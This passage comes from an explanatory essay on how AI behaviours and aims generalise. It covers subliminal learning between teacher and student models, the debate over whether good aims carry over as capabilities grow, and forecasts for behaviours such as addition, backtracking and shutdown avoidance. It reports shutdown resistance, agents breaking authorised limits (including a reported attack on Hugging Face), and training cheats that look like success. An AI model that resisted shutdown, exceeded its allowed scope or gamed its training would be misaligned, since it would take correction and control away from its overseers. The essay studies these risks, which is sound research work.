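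This worked when the teacher and student were copies of the same model, but not when they had started from different random weights. Cloud and colleagues explained this by proving that if two networks start from the same weights, then under certain conditions a small step towards imitating any of the teacher's outputs also moves the student towards the teacher in other respects. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that a network links preferences to number patterns in an essentially random way, so only a network with the same links can recover the preference from the numbers.

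*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested whether a shared starting point is necessary. It used versions of Pythia, a small open model with 160 million parameters, that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. For each pair, it compared students of a biased teacher with control students of an unbiased one.

| What teacher and student had in common | Students more biased than every control | Median gain among those students |
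|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the preferred animal. Even 19% is far more than chance would produce, and some preferences passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. So models can pass on preferences without a common origin, but the effect is then usually tiny.

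Part of the signal was how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed every other pattern. Students still picked up 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, but Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all the weights.

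Models from different companies can independently learn the link behind emergent misalignment, because they have all read text in which people who are reckless about one thing are reckless about others. A link between cats and particular numbers, by contrast, belongs mostly to one network and its descendants. A new model trained on an older model's output will probably inherit some of its quirks, especially if both started from the same base model. Removing every mention of a quirk from the text won't reliably prevent this.

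### Do good aims generalise as well as abilities?

All these experiments make small changes to existing models. Researchers have long disagreed about what will happen to a model's aims when its abilities grow far beyond its training. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argued that abilities will carry over to new situations but good aims won't. In his view, learners converge on the same lessons about thinking accurately, even from very different tasks, because the same logic underlies all of them. He thinks nothing similar leads learners to the aims their developers intended, because competence is compatible with almost any aim.

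Soares imagines a company that has trained an AI not to be overconfident and has also trained it, in many games, to let its operators shut it down. He predicts that once the AI can master fields such as physics and bioengineering, the training against overconfidence will still hold, because overconfidence gets in the way of any goal. But he expects the training to accept shutdown to fail, because staying on helps with almost any goal. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had more children, but people invented condoms once they were clever enough.

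*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 post written at the AI company Goodfire, adds that models tend to correct mistakes in their abilities but not in their aims. Suppose flawed training data has taught a model that answers to logarithm problems usually start with a 2. When it designs a bridge, its calculations will be inconsistent, and a capable model can find the error. If training meant to make a model nice has also taught it to want people to depend on it, no calculation will fail. Even if the model notices this desire, whether it removes the desire depends on its other desires, which came from the same flawed training.

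Quintin Pope replied to Soares in 2023 that the comparison with evolution is misleading. Evolution could shape people's genes but not what they learned during their lives, and most of that knowledge died with them. Human abilities rose sharply once culture allowed knowledge to build up over generations. AI training directly shapes what a model learns, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same sudden jump. Beren Millidge went further in 2024, arguing that good aims should generalise better than abilities because judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about, and because models are trained on an enormous amount of text about what people value.

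*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people will supervise AIs and how much AIs will do on their own. Supervision gives a model feedback on its aims as well as its results, while a model that learns by itself from whether its plans succeed gets feedback only on its abilities. The review tries to reconcile the two positions and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

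Findings on emergent misalignment partly support both sides. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code with just 200 benign examples, so good behaviour can also spread from a little data. But only a few thousand examples were needed to undo the earlier safety training, and the return to good behaviour might be conditional, as it was in the models trained on mixed data. Neither result tests what Soares predicted, because the models didn't become much more capable. He also wrote that a model's good answers to moral questions wouldn't count against his view, and conceded that this leaves little early evidence that could change a sceptic's or a supporter's mind.

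*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses whether different models learn the same concepts. Some people believe that Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 learned a general and perhaps natural concept of good. If they are right, other capable models trained on human data should learn a similar one, and it would be safer to leave important decisions to those models. If models learn this concept only under narrow conditions, a model could agree with people about everyday cases and still go wrong when it searches for the action that best fits its own concept. The post leaves open which of these is true.

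One commenter guessed that the human idea of good isn't a natural abstraction, though it might be one for anything that has to predict people. Another thought the idea reflects our history as social primates who cooperate with many non-relatives, in which case intelligent insects that lived in colonies might not share it. A third pointed out that having a concept is different from being motivated by it. People understand both selfishness and altruism without being wholly selfish or wholly altruistic.

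Nearly every capable language model should represent what people consider good, because predicting human text requires some grasp of it. Whether a model acts on that knowledge depends on what later training rewards and what the data associates with those rewards. For example, the fine-tuned models that gave harmful advice on many subjects probably needed a good grasp of what harms people.

### Forecasts for five behaviours

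Suppose a company whose models nobody has studied pretrains a new large language model on ordinary text, trains it to follow instructions, and then uses reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and longer tasks. The four questions suggest these forecasts for the model.

| Behaviour | Tasks that require it | Other solutions that score as well | What the data ties it to | Later training | Forecast |
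|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding correctly | Many | Few, for long numbers | Decimal notation | Rewards it | Almost certain |
| Planning rhymes | Few | Many | Set phrases and sounds | Mostly ignores it | Slight planning very likely; planning a whole line uncertain |
| Backtracking | Many long problems | Some | Written reasoning by people and other models | Usually rewards it | Very likely |
| Avoiding shutdown | Few | Many | Stories about AI; finishing tasks | Mixed | Likely in some situations; unlikely if instructions clearly put the shutdown first |
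| Staying within authorised scope | Many | Many, if nobody checks | Following instructions | Mixed | Likely in routine work; unreliable when breaking a limit pays |

Addition is the easiest behaviour to predict, because memorising answers doesn't work for long numbers and training rewards correct sums throughout. The main uncertainty is how the model will add, since architecture and tokenizer both affected the method that small networks learned.

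Every model that Maar and colleagues tested showed at least slight planning for rhymes, so a new model very likely will too. But a model can write acceptable verse by looking up the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, which leaves little pressure to plan the whole line. Reinforcement learning on long pieces of writing might increase that pressure, but only if it rewards the quality of the whole line.

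A reasoning model that never changed course would do badly on long problems, so reinforcement learning should strengthen backtracking if the base model already does it sometimes. This prediction is less certain when we don't know how the base model behaves, since the small Llama and Qwen models trained on Countdown differed in how much they backtracked beforehand. Most companies can now add many examples of backtracking to the training data, which makes the prediction more reliable. However, penalising long answers could remove backtracking from the model's written text.

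Shutdown resistance is much harder to forecast, because it depends heavily on wording. A new model with similar training will probably respond to the same wording much as the models in the shutdown experiments did. The main uncertainty is whether much more capable models will too. Soares predicts that they won't, and tests on current models can't rule that out.

Staying within authorised scope means using only the accounts, files and methods that a task allows. In routine work, a model loses nothing by respecting these limits, and instruction training rewards it for doing so. Training is less likely to produce this behaviour when a forbidden route scores better, as it did in Jose and Stastny's coding exercises and may have done for the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. A model that knows the limits may still break them, since a network can work something out and then override it,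 as Leela does with some checkmates. The largest unknown is how often a model can pass the company's own training exercises by breaking the rules. Outsiders can't see this, and the company may not know either, because a successful cheat looks like a success in its training scores.
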